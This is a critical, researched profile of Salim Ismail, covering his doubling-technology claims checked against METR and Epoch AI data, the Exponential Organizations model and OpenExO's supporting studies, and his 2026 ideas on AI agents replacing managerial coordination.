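# Salim Ismail on exponential technology, AGI and AI risk

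## Who Salim Ismail is and his argument from doubling technologies

Salim Ismail is a Canadian entrepreneur, author and public speaker who has lived in the United States for about 25 years. He lectures on what he calls exponential technologies, whose performance for a given price doubles at roughly regular intervals. He was the first executive director of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school for executives and entrepreneurs, and is the lead author of *Exponential Organizations* (2014), a management book. His central claim is that about a dozen technologies are now doubling at once, that this has never happened before, and that companies and governments are not ready for it.

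### Career

Ismail studied theoretical physics at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. According to Porchlight Books' author biography, *Salim Ismail*, he spent several years in management consulting and founded or operated seven early-stage companies. One of them, PubSub Concepts, did early work on the "real-time web", services that deliver new material to readers as soon as it appears. He was a vice president at Yahoo, where he built and ran Brickhouse, the company's internal incubator. Google bought his start-up Angstro in August 2010.

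Most of these biographical details come from publicity material. Wikipedia's article on Ismail carries a warning about paid editing, and his speaker biographies share whole sentences, so their agreement confirms little. They differ on how long he ran Singularity University. Personal Democracy's *Salim Ismail*, a conference biography, says he spent four years building the school, but that figure combines his time as director with his later role as its global ambassador. Live Forever Club's *Salim Ismail* gives two years for the directorship alone. The shorter figure fits a November 2019 Bloomberg story, excerpted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*, which reports that chief executive Rob Nail was leaving after eight years in charge and so had started in about 2011.

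Ismail has since built a consultancy, OpenExO, on the ideas of the 2014 book, and he appears regularly on Moonshots, Peter Diamandis's technology podcast.

### Singularity University

Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil founded Singularity University in 2008 and housed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The name comes from Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity", the point when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. The name fit loosely, and Ismail repeats a visiting physicist's remark that the place was neither a university nor about the singularity.

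The school marketed itself as an alternative to accredited graduate schools. According to Orlotti (2018), it began with a ten-week summer programme and later added conferences, a start-up incubator and week-long executive courses at $14,500 each. In 2013 it became a for-profit company. Start-ups that came out of it include Matternet, which set out to deliver goods by drone in places without roads, and the car-sharing service Getaround, according to *Singularity Group*, an encyclopedia article on the school. In Info-Tech's *The AI Comet Has Struck*, an interview, Ismail says specialists told the executives what to expect in fields such as biotechnology over the next three, five or seven years, which laboratories and companies were doing the most interesting work, and which turning points to watch for.

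In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation of the school. By the time of the 2019 story, the school's troubles included allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination, and the loss of an annual grant from Google. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, Nail (2018) responded that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organization and people who had since left. He wrote that Google had reduced its support because the school had chosen to suspend and redesign the programme Google funded, and that the same decision led to the dismissal of 14 staff. Twenty-one months later, Nail had also left and the school was cutting staff again.

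The lost grant and both rounds of cuts came years after Ismail had stopped running the school. By Nail's dating, some of the older accusations may overlap with Ismail's two years, but that is not evidence that Ismail did anything wrong. The school's troubles also have no bearing on whether technologies double. They count a little against the practical half of the curriculum, because the school charged executives for advice on managing an organization through rapid change and then managed its own rather badly. The fees are also a reason to check the numbers, because people who sell a forecast benefit from making it dramatic.

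### The doubling argument

Ismail starts from Moore's law, the long-running pattern in which computing power for a given price has doubled every couple of years. He argues that computing has now spread into other fields, which have begun to follow the same pattern. In the Info-Tech interview, he says that the price-performance of drones doubles every nine months, the resolution of brain imaging every year and solar energy every 22 months. He gives an overall range of six to 30 months, but puts AI far below it, at "8 to 10 weeks".

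Ismail often doesn't say what is doubling, which matters a good deal. He says solar energy has doubled every 22 months for about 40 years. That would be about 22 doublings, or a factor of about four million. Solar panel prices have fallen by a factor of a few hundred at most over such a period, which is only about eight halvings, or one every five years. The 22-month figure seems closer to the pace at which the world has installed panels, which depends on demand as well as technology.

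Better-documented figures partly support him. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. If those multiples compare compound rates, as seems likely, the halving time is about 13 months for sequencing, about 19 months for computing and nearly five years for batteries. The first two are well within Ismail's range, but the battery figure is outside it.

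He next argues that these technologies multiply one another's effects when combined. In his examples, drones and computing give electric flying cars, and cryptography and computing give blockchains. He also describes a loop in which cheap energy powers more machine intelligence, which yields new capabilities that make energy cheaper still. The arithmetic can work as he says if the value of a product really is one technology's performance times another's. Their growth rates then add, so doubling times of nine and 22 months combine into one of about six and a half months. But the cost of most products is a sum of separate costs. If software makes up 30% of the cost of a delivery drone and becomes free, the drone gets 30% cheaper, and any further savings have to come from other things, such as the motors, batteries or insurance.

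The third step, which Ismail considers more important than the doubling itself, is that anyone can now afford advanced technology that only governments and large corporate laboratories used to have. He says that whether you spend $20 a month or a million on AI, you get "basically the same thing". That is roughly true of access to a good model, but a larger budget lets you set it to do more work. His other example is space launch, where he puts the price at $600 million for a Space Shuttle flight, $60 million with SpaceX's reusable rockets, and a forecast $6 million soon with Relativity Space, a younger company. The tenfold drop that he counts as already achieved is a remarkable saving, but over the 20 years he mentions it comes to one halving every six years, which is much slower than a doubling every 30 months.

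Ismail thinks people miss all this because they extrapolate in straight lines. He illustrates the difference with 30 steps. At a metre each, they take him to the other end of his house, and anyone can guess where he will be a third or two thirds of the way through. If the distance doubles at every step instead, it reaches 2³⁰ metres, or about 1.07 billion, which is nearly 27 times round the Earth (he says 26). After ten doublings he has gone about one kilometre, and after 20 about 1,050 kilometres, a thousandth of the final distance, so an observer two thirds of the way through would see very little sign of what was coming.

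Ismail's second illustration is folding a sheet of paper 0.1 millimetres thick. Thirteen folds make it 0.8 metres thick, and 20 make it 105 metres, about the length of a football field. Ismail says that 50 folds would reach the Sun, but the thickness would be 2⁵⁰ × 0.1 millimetres, or about 113 million kilometres, which is three quarters of the way. The error doesn't weaken his point, since one more fold would reach one and a half times the distance to the Sun.

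### How fast AI is improving

Ismail says that "AI today is doubling every 8 to 10 weeks," but he doesn't name a measure. That rate would mean 37-fold to 90-fold growth in a year. Two research groups publish figures precise enough to test his claim.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they take measures the difficulty. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which the researchers estimate by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. In early 2025 the best models had time horizons of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving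 rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

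The two results, tenfold and 13-fold, are similar in size but measure different things. A time horizon measures the most difficult work the best models can do, regardless of price. Epoch AI's figure measures the price of an ability that already exists. Prices could collapse even in a year when no model gained new abilities, and a breakthrough could lengthen the time horizon while costing more than anything before it. Ismail defines an exponential technology by its performance for a given price, which is closer to Epoch AI's measure.

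| What is doubling or halving | Interval | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| "AI", measure not named (Ismail) | 8–10 weeks | 37- to 90-fold |
| Task length, 2019 to early 2025 (Ziegler and colleagues) | about 30 weeks | 3.3-fold |
| Task length, late 2026 (Kinniment and colleagues) | about 16 weeks | 10-fold |
| Price of a given score, average (Roodman and Bye) | about 14 weeks | 13-fold |
| The same, when models first reach the score | about 8 weeks | 75-fold |
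| The same, two years later | about 23 weeks | 4.7-fold |

One measure supports Ismail's figure. After a model first reaches a given level of performance, the price of that performance halves about every eight weeks at first. The decline then slows, and Roodman and Bye suspect that part of the early fall is a premium disappearing as competitors catch up. As a description of AI's general pace, "8 to 10 weeks" is too fast by a factor of about one and a half to two. Compounding, as Ismail himself teaches, makes that difference large. Over two years, METR's rate gives a hundredfold increase, while his gives between 1,350-fold and 8,200-fold.

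Measurement error is unlikely to close the gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Ismail's point about psychology has better support. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The forecast had assumed exponential growth, and the uncertainty was about the doubling time. In November METR estimated a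 horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models, close to the original forecast, though on a new and harder set of tasks. Knowing that growth is exponential is evidently not enough to predict it well, and a wrong doubling time can make a forecast too high or too low.

### The S-curve objection

Ismail concedes that the fiftieth fold of the paper would be hard. An ordinary sheet can be folded only about seven times. Critics of exponential forecasts say that technologies improve along an S-shaped curve: slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach some physical or economic limit. Progress also gets more expensive. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. On this view, Moore's law continued only because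 companies kept spending more on each doubling.

Kurzweil's standard reply is that as one technology's S-curve flattens, another technology begins a new one. Computing moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, each taking over as its predecessor reached its limits, so the overall trend stayed exponential. This history is right, but it works as a forecast only if the next successor arrives in time. Sometimes none does, as with airliners, which fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s.

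For AI, the recent evidence leans towards Kurzweil. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve to its data. Its researchers have seen no sign of slowing, and the first half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That resemblance also means nobody can rule out a ceiling. The price data show something like stacking, as the price of each level of performance falls more slowly over time while prices for new levels begin to fall steeply.

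The training method has also changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, credits the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its score. This new curve, which is taking over from an old one, may also have a limit, because companies could raise spending on this kind of training very fast while it was a small part of their budgets, but they cannot do so indefinitely.

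As for the objection that research is getting harder, AI may now be supplying some of the extra researchers. METR examined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from the inside in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI's own contribution to the research, and METR observed no strong diminishing returns. This is the most direct evidence against the objection, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it allowed more than one interpretation.

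The sceptics' strongest evidence now concerns which tasks AI is getting better at. METR's tasks are mostly ones that a computer can mark. Newsroom America reports that when METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations, they judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026), a writer on technology and energy who has taught at Singularity University, compares the benchmark trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own staff's work. The trend implies that in September 2026 the best models should succeed four times out of five on tasks of nearly 27 hours. Naam estimates that the figure was 133 times shorter inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times shorter inside Google (about nine minutes). The exact ratios are unreliable, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figure using a second index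 and some of the tasks that employees give a model may be impossible for anyone. The growth rates are a more serious problem for Ismail, because a few more doublings would close a fixed gap. Naam finds that between June and October the length of real work tasks that models could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend, so the gap was widening.

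## Exponential Organizations: the book, the immune system idea and OpenExO

Ismail's advice to companies assumes only that technology now changes faster than a large organization can reorganize itself, and doesn't depend on exact doubling times. In the Info-Tech interview, he says that executives at Singularity University heard a week of lectures about this change and then wanted to know what to do on Monday. He wrote *Exponential Organizations* with Michael Malone and Yuri van Geest in response. The book is about how to build an organization that can grow as fast as its technology.

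They spent a year and a half studying the fastest-growing start-ups of the time and describing what these had in common. "We didn't invent anything," Ismail says. He gives the number of companies as 150 in that interview, 200 in Pereira's OpenExO article *Breakthrough Data*, and about 100 in an interview with the consulting firm BCG. An exponential organization, or ExO, is one that performs about ten times better, faster or cheaper than others in its field.

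### The model

Ismail says every ExO has a massive transformative purpose (MTP), a public aim too large for the company ever to finish. Google's is to organize the world's information. Ten further attributes form two acronyms, SCALE for what the company draws from outside and IDEAS for how it runs itself. OpenExO's *ExO Attributes*, a chapter of the book's second edition, defines them roughly as follows.

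| Group | Attribute | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | Staff on demand | Outside workers, hired as needed, in place of permanent employees |
| SCALE | Community and crowd | Ideas, checking and sometimes money from enthusiasts and the public |
| SCALE | AI and algorithms | Software that finds patterns in data and automates work |
| SCALE | Leveraged assets | Renting, sharing or borrowing property and equipment |
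| SCALE | Engagement | Games, reputation scores and prizes that keep outsiders taking part |
| IDEAS | Interfaces | Processes that sort what arrives from outside and send it to the right place |
| IDEAS | Dashboards | Live performance figures that everyone in the company can see |
| IDEAS | Experimentation | Small, quick tests of new ideas in every department |
| IDEAS | Autonomy | Small mixed teams that make their own decisions |
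| IDEAS | Social technologies | Shared online tools for open conversation among staff |

Ismail says that a large company with such a purpose needs at least four of the ten to see a radical improvement. One of his examples is TED, once a single conference for about 1,000 people a year. Its new owner, Chris Anderson, gave it a purpose (spreading ideas), put the talks on YouTube and let others run local events under the TEDx name. Within about five years it was a global media brand. The expansion cost TED very little because volunteers in each city did most of the work.

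### Airbnb and Hyatt

Ismail now sees the low cost of adding supply as the key to the model's economics. The internet had already made it cheap to find customers, and companies such as Airbnb made it cheap to find things to sell them. When someone lists a spare bedroom, Airbnb gains a room for the cost of a web page and a little administration, whereas Hyatt, he says, has to build a hotel. Suppose a hotel room costs $300,000 to build and a new listing costs Airbnb $100. Adding 10,000 rooms would then cost Hyatt $3 billion and take several years, while Airbnb would spend $1 million and take perhaps a few weeks.

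The writer Jeremy Rifkin made much the same argument six months before the book came out, in *The rise of the sharing economy* (Los Angeles Times, 2014). He added that hosts can undercut hotels because they have already paid the mortgage and the property tax.

But Airbnb's hosts still have to buy sheets, clean up and wait in for guests, often at a higher cost per night than a hotel with full-time staff. Hyatt is also a poor contrast to Airbnb, because other investors own most of the hotels that carry its name and Hyatt collects fees for running or franchising them. Both companies grow largely by using other people's buildings, and Airbnb's real advantage is that the buildings it lists already exist.

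The same way of counting makes some of the figures in the 2014 book look more impressive. Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Review* repeats the book's finding that Airbnb had 90 times more listings per employee. The ratio counts the people on Airbnb's payroll and leaves out the hosts and cleaners.

### The second edition and Coase's theory

The second edition came out in 2023, with Peter Diamandis as an additional author. It kept the eleven attributes but renamed "algorithms" to "AI and algorithms". One chapter, OpenExO's *The New Rules*, cites ChatGPT as an example of fast growth, with 100 million users in two months. AI was still one tool among many in this edition, and Ismail did not rebuild the model around it until his 2026 sequel.

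The bolder addition was an attack on Ronald Coase, the economist who explained in 1937 why firms exist. Buying work on the market costs more than its price, since the buyer also has to find a supplier, negotiate, write a contract and check the result. Inside a firm, a manager can tell an employee what to do, but this also has costs, which rise as the firm grows. According to IMD (2026), a Swiss business school, a firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

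Ismail takes from Coase only the idea that big companies have lower internal costs. He says that phones, the internet and AI have reversed this, and OpenExO's *Lesson 6. Smaller Beats Bigger* says "Coase's Law" is dead. His example is a web page, which takes months of approvals inside a company and costs $50 from a freelancer.

The web page is a good example of Coase's theory working. In *Naval Ravikant Email and the Future of Work*, Newport says the theory predicts that the internet will shrink firms, because a firm should buy more outside work when it gets cheaper. Coase also saw that an invention may lower costs both inside and outside the firm, in which case firms can grow or shrink depending on which costs fall further. Amazon, one of Ismail's model companies, grew from about 150,000 employees at the end of 2014 to 1.6 million at the end of 2021. A later paper by Ismail and Shelton,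 *The New Boundary of the Firm*, is closer to Coase. It accepts that AI makes coordination cheaper both inside and outside the company, and concludes that companies will survive.

### The corporate immune system

Ismail draws on his time at Yahoo to explain why established companies don't simply copy the start-ups. In Growth Institute's *Is Your Corporate Immune System Killing Innovation and Hindering Growth?*, he writes that he set up the Brickhouse incubator in 2007 and it lost its autonomy within weeks. Yahoo wanted products for its existing business, while Ismail wanted to enter new markets. Other departments complained that Brickhouse was taking the best people and might be competing with them. By the end, he was spending 80% of his time protecting his teams from the rest of the company. Yahoo closed the unit in 2008.

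The metaphor came later, from Jeff Kowalski, then chief technology officer of the design-software company Autodesk. According to OpenExO's *(s)Mothered By the Immune System*, a parent company treats a disruptive project as an infection and sends antibodies, such as withheld approvals, missing resources or attacks on someone's career. *The Corporate Immune System*, a 2006 management blog post, had already used the image for the way firms reject people and ideas that arrive through a merger, and warned that the rejection doesn't show whether the ideas were good.

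That warning also applies to ideas that their inventors think are good. OpenExO's list of typical immune responses includes the complaint that a strategy is unproven and would waste capital, and sometimes that complaint is correct. OpenExO's *The Success Imperative* (2022) says that IBM put $15 billion into its Watson AI project, which its chief executive called a moonshot, before selling it for about $1 billion. Some internal resistance would have helped IBM. Yahoo closed Brickhouse at the end of a year in which it had fought off a takeover by Microsoft and begun cutting about 1,500 jobs, and a company in that position may close an incubator even if it likes it.

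### Building at the edge

Ismail's remedy is to leave the main organization alone and build the new business at its edge, an approach he credits to the consultant John Hagel. The company picks a market that could one day become its main business, recruits its most restless employees and moves them to separate premises. It gives them little money, since a large budget attracts attention, and keeps them away from its existing products at first. In 2026 Ismail still recommends keeping the unit as secret as possible, even from the chief financial officer. If the unit succeeds, he advises spinning it off rather than bringing it back inside.

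Research on separate units supports half of this. In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. Fifteen were in units that had their own staff, processes and culture, and whose heads belonged to the company's senior management. More than 90% of those reached their goals. Four were in independent teams outside the management hierarchy, and none of those did. The sample is small, but both designs separated the new work from the old, so separation alone can't explain the difference. The successful units could draw on the parent's money, customers and expertise because senior managers made sure of it. A unit that the finance chief doesn't know about will have difficulty getting those resources.

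Ismail's own best example supports the same conclusion. In 2012 Jack Abraham, a young manager at eBay, proposed turning the company's home page into a feed of items that each user might like. Chief executive John Donahoe offered whatever money and people the project needed and asked only that the team keep quiet about it. Abraham's team flew to Sydney and came back two weeks later with a prototype, which became a central part of the site. The team did hide from the rest of eBay, but it had the chief executive's backing and an open budget, and it was rebuilding the main product, which broke at least two of Ismail's rules. Ismail seems to have moved towards O'Reilly and Tushman's view since then. In *The Organizational Singularity*, his 2026 sequel, the edge unit has three to five people and reports directly to the chief executive.

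His other favourite case is Nespresso. In the Info-Tech interview, Ismail says that Nestlé ran the coffee-capsule business unsuccessfully as an ordinary product line until, "after reading the book", it moved the team to a separate building and sales took off. This can't be right, because Nestlé set up Nespresso as a separate company in 1986, 28 years before the book, and Nespresso was selling billions of francs' worth of coffee a year by the time the book appeared. In Chameleon Collective's *Oh Ship Show Presents Building Exponential Organizations*, he leaves the book out of the story but says that the separated business was worth billions "almost instantly". Nespresso didn't break even until about the mid-1990s. It is still a fair example of a business that did better when separated from its parent, though Nestlé had to be patient.

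### OpenExO and the ExO Sprint

In 2015 the chief information officer of Procter & Gamble, where Ismail says the book had become required reading, asked to work with him. Ismail wanted to test his ideas about the immune system, and the company gave him a division for ten weeks. The trial became the ExO Sprint. *Exponential Transformation* (Ismail, Palao and Lapierre, 2019) is a handbook for the sprint.

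A Sprint begins with preparation and a session meant to convince leaders that their industry is about to change. Employees then form teams, some to design new ventures for the edge and others to find ways to adapt the existing business. In the first half, the teams collect ideas and pitch them to outside critics, who help narrow them down. In the second half, they build rough prototypes and test them with customers. In the last week, they present the remaining ideas to the leadership, which decides what to fund.

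Ismail says the Sprint "reliably" moves a company's leadership, culture and management thinking three years ahead in ten weeks, and that he and his colleagues have now run it about 100 times. He doesn't say how to measure a year's progress in management thinking. One could test the claim by running the Sprint in some divisions but not in similar ones, then comparing how many new products each had on sale two years later. No independent evaluation of any kind appears to exist. A speaker biography credits Ismail's firms with "billions of dollars of return on investment" for clients including Procter & Gamble, Visa and the mining company BHP. It gives no breakdown, though the client list does show that large companies were willing to pay for the firms' services.

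Ismail didn't want to run a consulting firm, so he trained other people to do the consulting. By his count, OpenExO now has 44,000 members in 150 countries, and he describes it as a distributed McKinsey.

### What a sample of winners can show

The model's main weakness is that Ismail and his co-authors derived it by studying companies that had already succeeded and listing what they shared. Suppose that 90% of all start-ups announce a grand purpose and that it makes no difference to their chances. About 135 of 150 winners would still have one, and a study of the winners would report it as a reason for their success. The office-rental company WeWork set out to "elevate the world's consciousness" and still went bankrupt in 2023. A sample of winners can show that the attributes are compatible with fast growth and suggest what to test. Learning whether they improve a company's odds requires counting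 how often failed companies had them too.

Later events offer a rough check on the book's 2014 choice of companies. Tesla's market value rose from under $30 billion to more than $1 trillion in seven years. Airbnb went public successfully in 2020, and Microsoft paid $7.5 billion for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Bridgespan (2016) names three lesser-known companies that the book also praised. Google bought one of them, the data-science competition site Kaggle. Quirky, which made household gadgets from ideas sent in by the public, went bankrupt in 2015, within a year of the book's publication. Shapeways, a 3D-printing service, went bankrupt in 2024, though some of its former managers later revived it. The second edition also held up LendingClub as an example. LendingClub began by matching borrowers with individual lenders, but by the time of that edition it had lost its founder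 in a scandal over loan sales, stopped taking money from small investors and bought a bank.

This is a good record for a list of young companies, since most young companies fail. It is hard to say how good, because the authors chose firms that were already growing fast. OpenExO's *The Outstanding Performance of ExOs* reports that the top ten on the book's original list rose 9.9-fold in value over eight years, against 2.5-fold for the S&P 500. That figure covers value only "where fully measurable", so it may well leave out companies that went bankrupt or stayed private.

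### OpenExO's own study

OpenExO has made one serious attempt to include companies that did badly, using a score called the Exponential Quotient, which is based on 21 questions worth up to four points each. In 2015, members of the OpenExO community, working with Hult International Business School, scored the 100 largest American companies. *The Success Imperative* follows the ten highest and ten lowest scorers from 2014 to 2021.

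| Measure | Top ten | Bottom ten | Multiple reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in market value, per year | 24.0% | 0.6% | 40 |
| Growth in revenue, per year | 13.0% | 0.14% | 2.6 |
| Profit as a share of sales | 18.7% | about 2.7% | 6.8 |
| Revenue as a share of assets | 88.2% | about 7.5% | 11.7 |

The first figure is the best known, and OpenExO advertises it as "40x higher shareholder returns". It comes from dividing the top group's growth rate, 24.0, by the bottom group's, 0.6. But $100 in the top group grew to about $530 and $100 in the bottom group to about $105, a difference of about five times. For revenue, OpenExO compared the totals; dividing the growth rates would have given a multiple of 93. Market value also leaves out dividends, which are a large part of the return from the pipeline companies and oil refiners in the bottom group.

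The last row looks odd too. HCA, a hospital company in the bottom ten, had revenue equal to 118% of its assets, well above the figure for the top ten. The bottom ten's figure is only 7.5%, probably because the group includes Fannie Mae, a mortgage financier whose assets of more than $3 trillion would dominate any combined total.

A larger problem is that the study mostly compares industries. In an interview with Diamandis that Pereira quotes, Ismail said technology companies scored highest and resource companies lowest. Technology shares rose sharply in those years, while the revenues of the refiners Valero and Phillips 66 more than halved between 2013 and 2020 before oil prices recovered. The test is also partly circular, because OpenExO says the attributes came from Google, Amazon and Apple. Ismail reports an R-squared of 0.82 between scores and stock performance, which is a close correlation,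 but one that would appear in any period when technology companies outperformed oil companies.

Comparisons within an industry are more useful, and the clearest one goes against the model. Costco scored 32.0 and Walmart 42.7, yet Costco's revenue grew by about 8% a year and Walmart's by 2.2%. General Electric made the top ten and then lost nearly 40% of its revenue. OpenExO says General Electric lost its exponential attributes after the survey and Costco acquired some. But two of the strengths it credits to Costco's transformation, paid membership and a small range of goods, go back to the 1980s. If OpenExO can explain any failure by lost attributes and any success by gained ones, no result could count against its theory.

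*How exponential organizations outcompete(d) their traditional counterparts (in the past eight years)?* (Kristóf and Nagpal, 2024) reports the same four multiples in an academic journal. Chander Nagpal, an OpenExO coach, led the original analysis, so the paper is not an independent replication.

OpenExO uses the study to sell the remedy for the problem that Ismail's books describe. OpenExO's *Fortune 100*, a download page where visitors can also book a workshop with Ismail, attributes the results to "organizations implementing the ExO Success formula". Pereira explains that the survey scored companies whether or not they had ever used his model. The study therefore can't show what effect adopting the model would have.

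## The Organizational Singularity: AI agents, jobs and abundance

In 2026 Ismail rebuilt his model of the company around AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. He describes the model in *The Organizational Singularity*, a book-length manuscript that he wrote with contributors and keeps revising online.

### Coordination without managers

In version 24, dated June 2026, Ismail argues that agents will bring the cost of coordinating work close to zero. Large companies spend much of their time finding information, approving requests, checking progress and reporting upwards. He estimates that agents can already do 80 to 90% of middle managers' coordination work, though not the part of the job that requires judgment. Once agents take over this work, he sees a hierarchy as just a slow way of passing messages. He says Coase's reason for having firms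 then "collapses", but the company survives as an "accountability shell" because someone still has to sign contracts and answer for mistakes. He calls the redesigned company ExO 3.0.

He then partly retracts this, writing that companies will have new costs, such as checking what agents produce and deciding how far to trust them. Suppose a manager needs ten hours to write a report, and an agent does it in a minute but the manager needs two hours to check it. The report now takes a fifth of the manager's time, which makes it much cheaper but far from free.

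His best evidence is a 2026 preprint by Harang Ju of Johns Hopkins University, who reasons that a task needs coordination only if new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Two departments that spend from one budget have to coordinate, because one purchase may rule out another, but two clerks adding names to a mailing list don't. Ju found that 74% of 65 common business workflows could run correctly without coordination, but only 42% of a much larger set of job tasks. Ismail notes that a workflow can run correctly without running well. The result also has little to do with AI, since companies could have dropped that coordination years ago.

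### Workflows that improve themselves

Ismail's claim about self-improvement has become more modest. According to OpenExO's summary of a March 2026 version, agents "improve themselves continuously". By June he was describing "workflow-level recursive improvement", which he distinguishes from an AI redesigning itself.

For example, an agent may flag too many honest invoices as suspicious. Staff overrule it and record why. Another agent reviews their reasons and proposes a looser threshold, which the system tests on old invoices for which the correct decisions are known. If the new threshold does better, it goes live, and if it later does worse, the system restores the old one. This improves the procedure without changing the underlying AI model.

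This is believable, and good software teams already work much like this. Ismail goes further, saying that early adopters in information businesses will have an unbridgeable lead within months. But a procedure has only so much waste to remove. Once people handle just 5% of the invoices, further improvements can save only the work on that 5%. A competitor who starts late can also buy a newer model and skip some of the early mistakes.

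### One workflow through REWRITE

REWRITE is Ismail's method for getting a company to this point. In March the letters stood for seven steps; by June there were six, which no longer spell anything. He recommends starting with supplier invoices, and his worked example fits the steps roughly like this:

1. **Backcast.** Executives describe the company as if it were already 2031 and the change had worked, then plan backwards. Software pays routine invoices in seconds, and people see only the doubtful ones.
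2. **Assess.** Leaders score the company from 1 to 10 on eight measures, such as how many decisions it makes without a manager's signature. A total of 56 or more means it is ready.
3. **Extract.** Interviewers, some of them AI agents, get the accounts staff to explain their unwritten rules, such as which supplier tends to bill twice.
4. **Strip.** The company drops approvals and reports that serve no purpose, then rates each remaining task from 1 to 5 for how well an agent could do it. Agents get the 4s and 5s.
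5. **Build.** A small unit at the edge of the company runs the agents on the same invoices as the accounts department for at least 30 days. If the agents do better on measures agreed beforehand, the company shuts the old process down.
6. **Rewire.** After several workflows have moved, small teams replace departments, and a manager has 20 or more people instead of six.

In the finished system, a $4,200 invoice arrives by email. Agents match it to the purchase order and the delivery record, find nothing odd and schedule the payment, all in eight seconds. A $187,000 invoice from a supplier whose contract is capped at $50,000 goes to the financial controller, who needs about six minutes to decide what to do.

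Ismail says each employee can then handle 12,000 invoices a month instead of 1,200. A company with 30,000 invoices a month would need two or three people instead of 25. The arithmetic works, since 2.5 people would have about eight to 16 minutes for each doubtful invoice. But he names no company that got these results, and his comparison assumes that people now handle every invoice. Ordinary accounting software has matched invoices to orders for decades, so many companies would gain less.

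The assessment also has a problem, because leaders score their own firms and their scores differ by role. On slides from August 2026, Ismail reports that 136 founders and executives took it and that 22% were ready. Chief executives gave their firms an average of 49 out of 80, while executives in charge of AI or transformation gave about 35. One group is probably wrong about its companies, and the likelier error is that the chief executives are too optimistic. The same slides advertise a coaching programme at $7,500 a month.

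Ismail admits that the third step asks people to help build their own replacement. He would set aside 10 to 15% of the savings for retraining, severance and the cost of running two systems. If the savings equal a year's wages for the eliminated jobs, this is between five and eight weeks' pay per job. He also says people need six to 12 months of practice to learn the new kind of work.

### The Fiduciary Wedge

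The "Fiduciary Wedge" is Ismail's name for the gap between what AI can do and what it can be held accountable for. An agent can approve a loan, but nobody can sue it, fire it or send it to prison. He therefore wants a named person to answer for each agent's decisions.

That person works "above the loop", setting limits in advance, checking results and handling exceptions. Someone in the loop approves each decision, which is slow. With nobody responsible, the company would break the law sooner or later.

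Ismail isn't consistent about what agents may decide without a person. In his workshop slides, under the heading of the human review queue, he says any decision touching money goes to a named person, but in the invoice example, agents approve payments of up to $10,000 with no human involved. Under the stricter rule, every invoice would go to a person, and most of the saving would disappear.

The looser rule can work. The finance chief would answer for at least 27,000 payments a month that nobody had read, but finance chiefs already sign accounts they haven't checked line by line, and auditors test samples. Ismail's design includes daily sample tests. Cases like the arbitration service he describes are harder. Agents review the file, argue both sides and draft a decision, and the arbitrator then decides whether to agree, but an arbitrator who hasn't read the file has little basis for disagreeing.

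It is also unclear where the next generation of arbitrators and controllers will come from. Ismail warns that a company that automates all its junior work will run out of senior people within a decade. Banks already face this problem. Fortune (2026) reports that AI can now produce the presentations and valuation models that are widely seen as how junior bankers learn.

### What companies have gained so far

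Ismail is frank about the poor returns from AI. He cites a survey in which only 27% of executives said AI had met their expectations for return on investment, and McKinsey's finding that more than 80% of firms saw no effect on profits. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer couldn't connect the spending to new features.

Later figures are a little better. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, about the same as the 39% in its 2025 survey.

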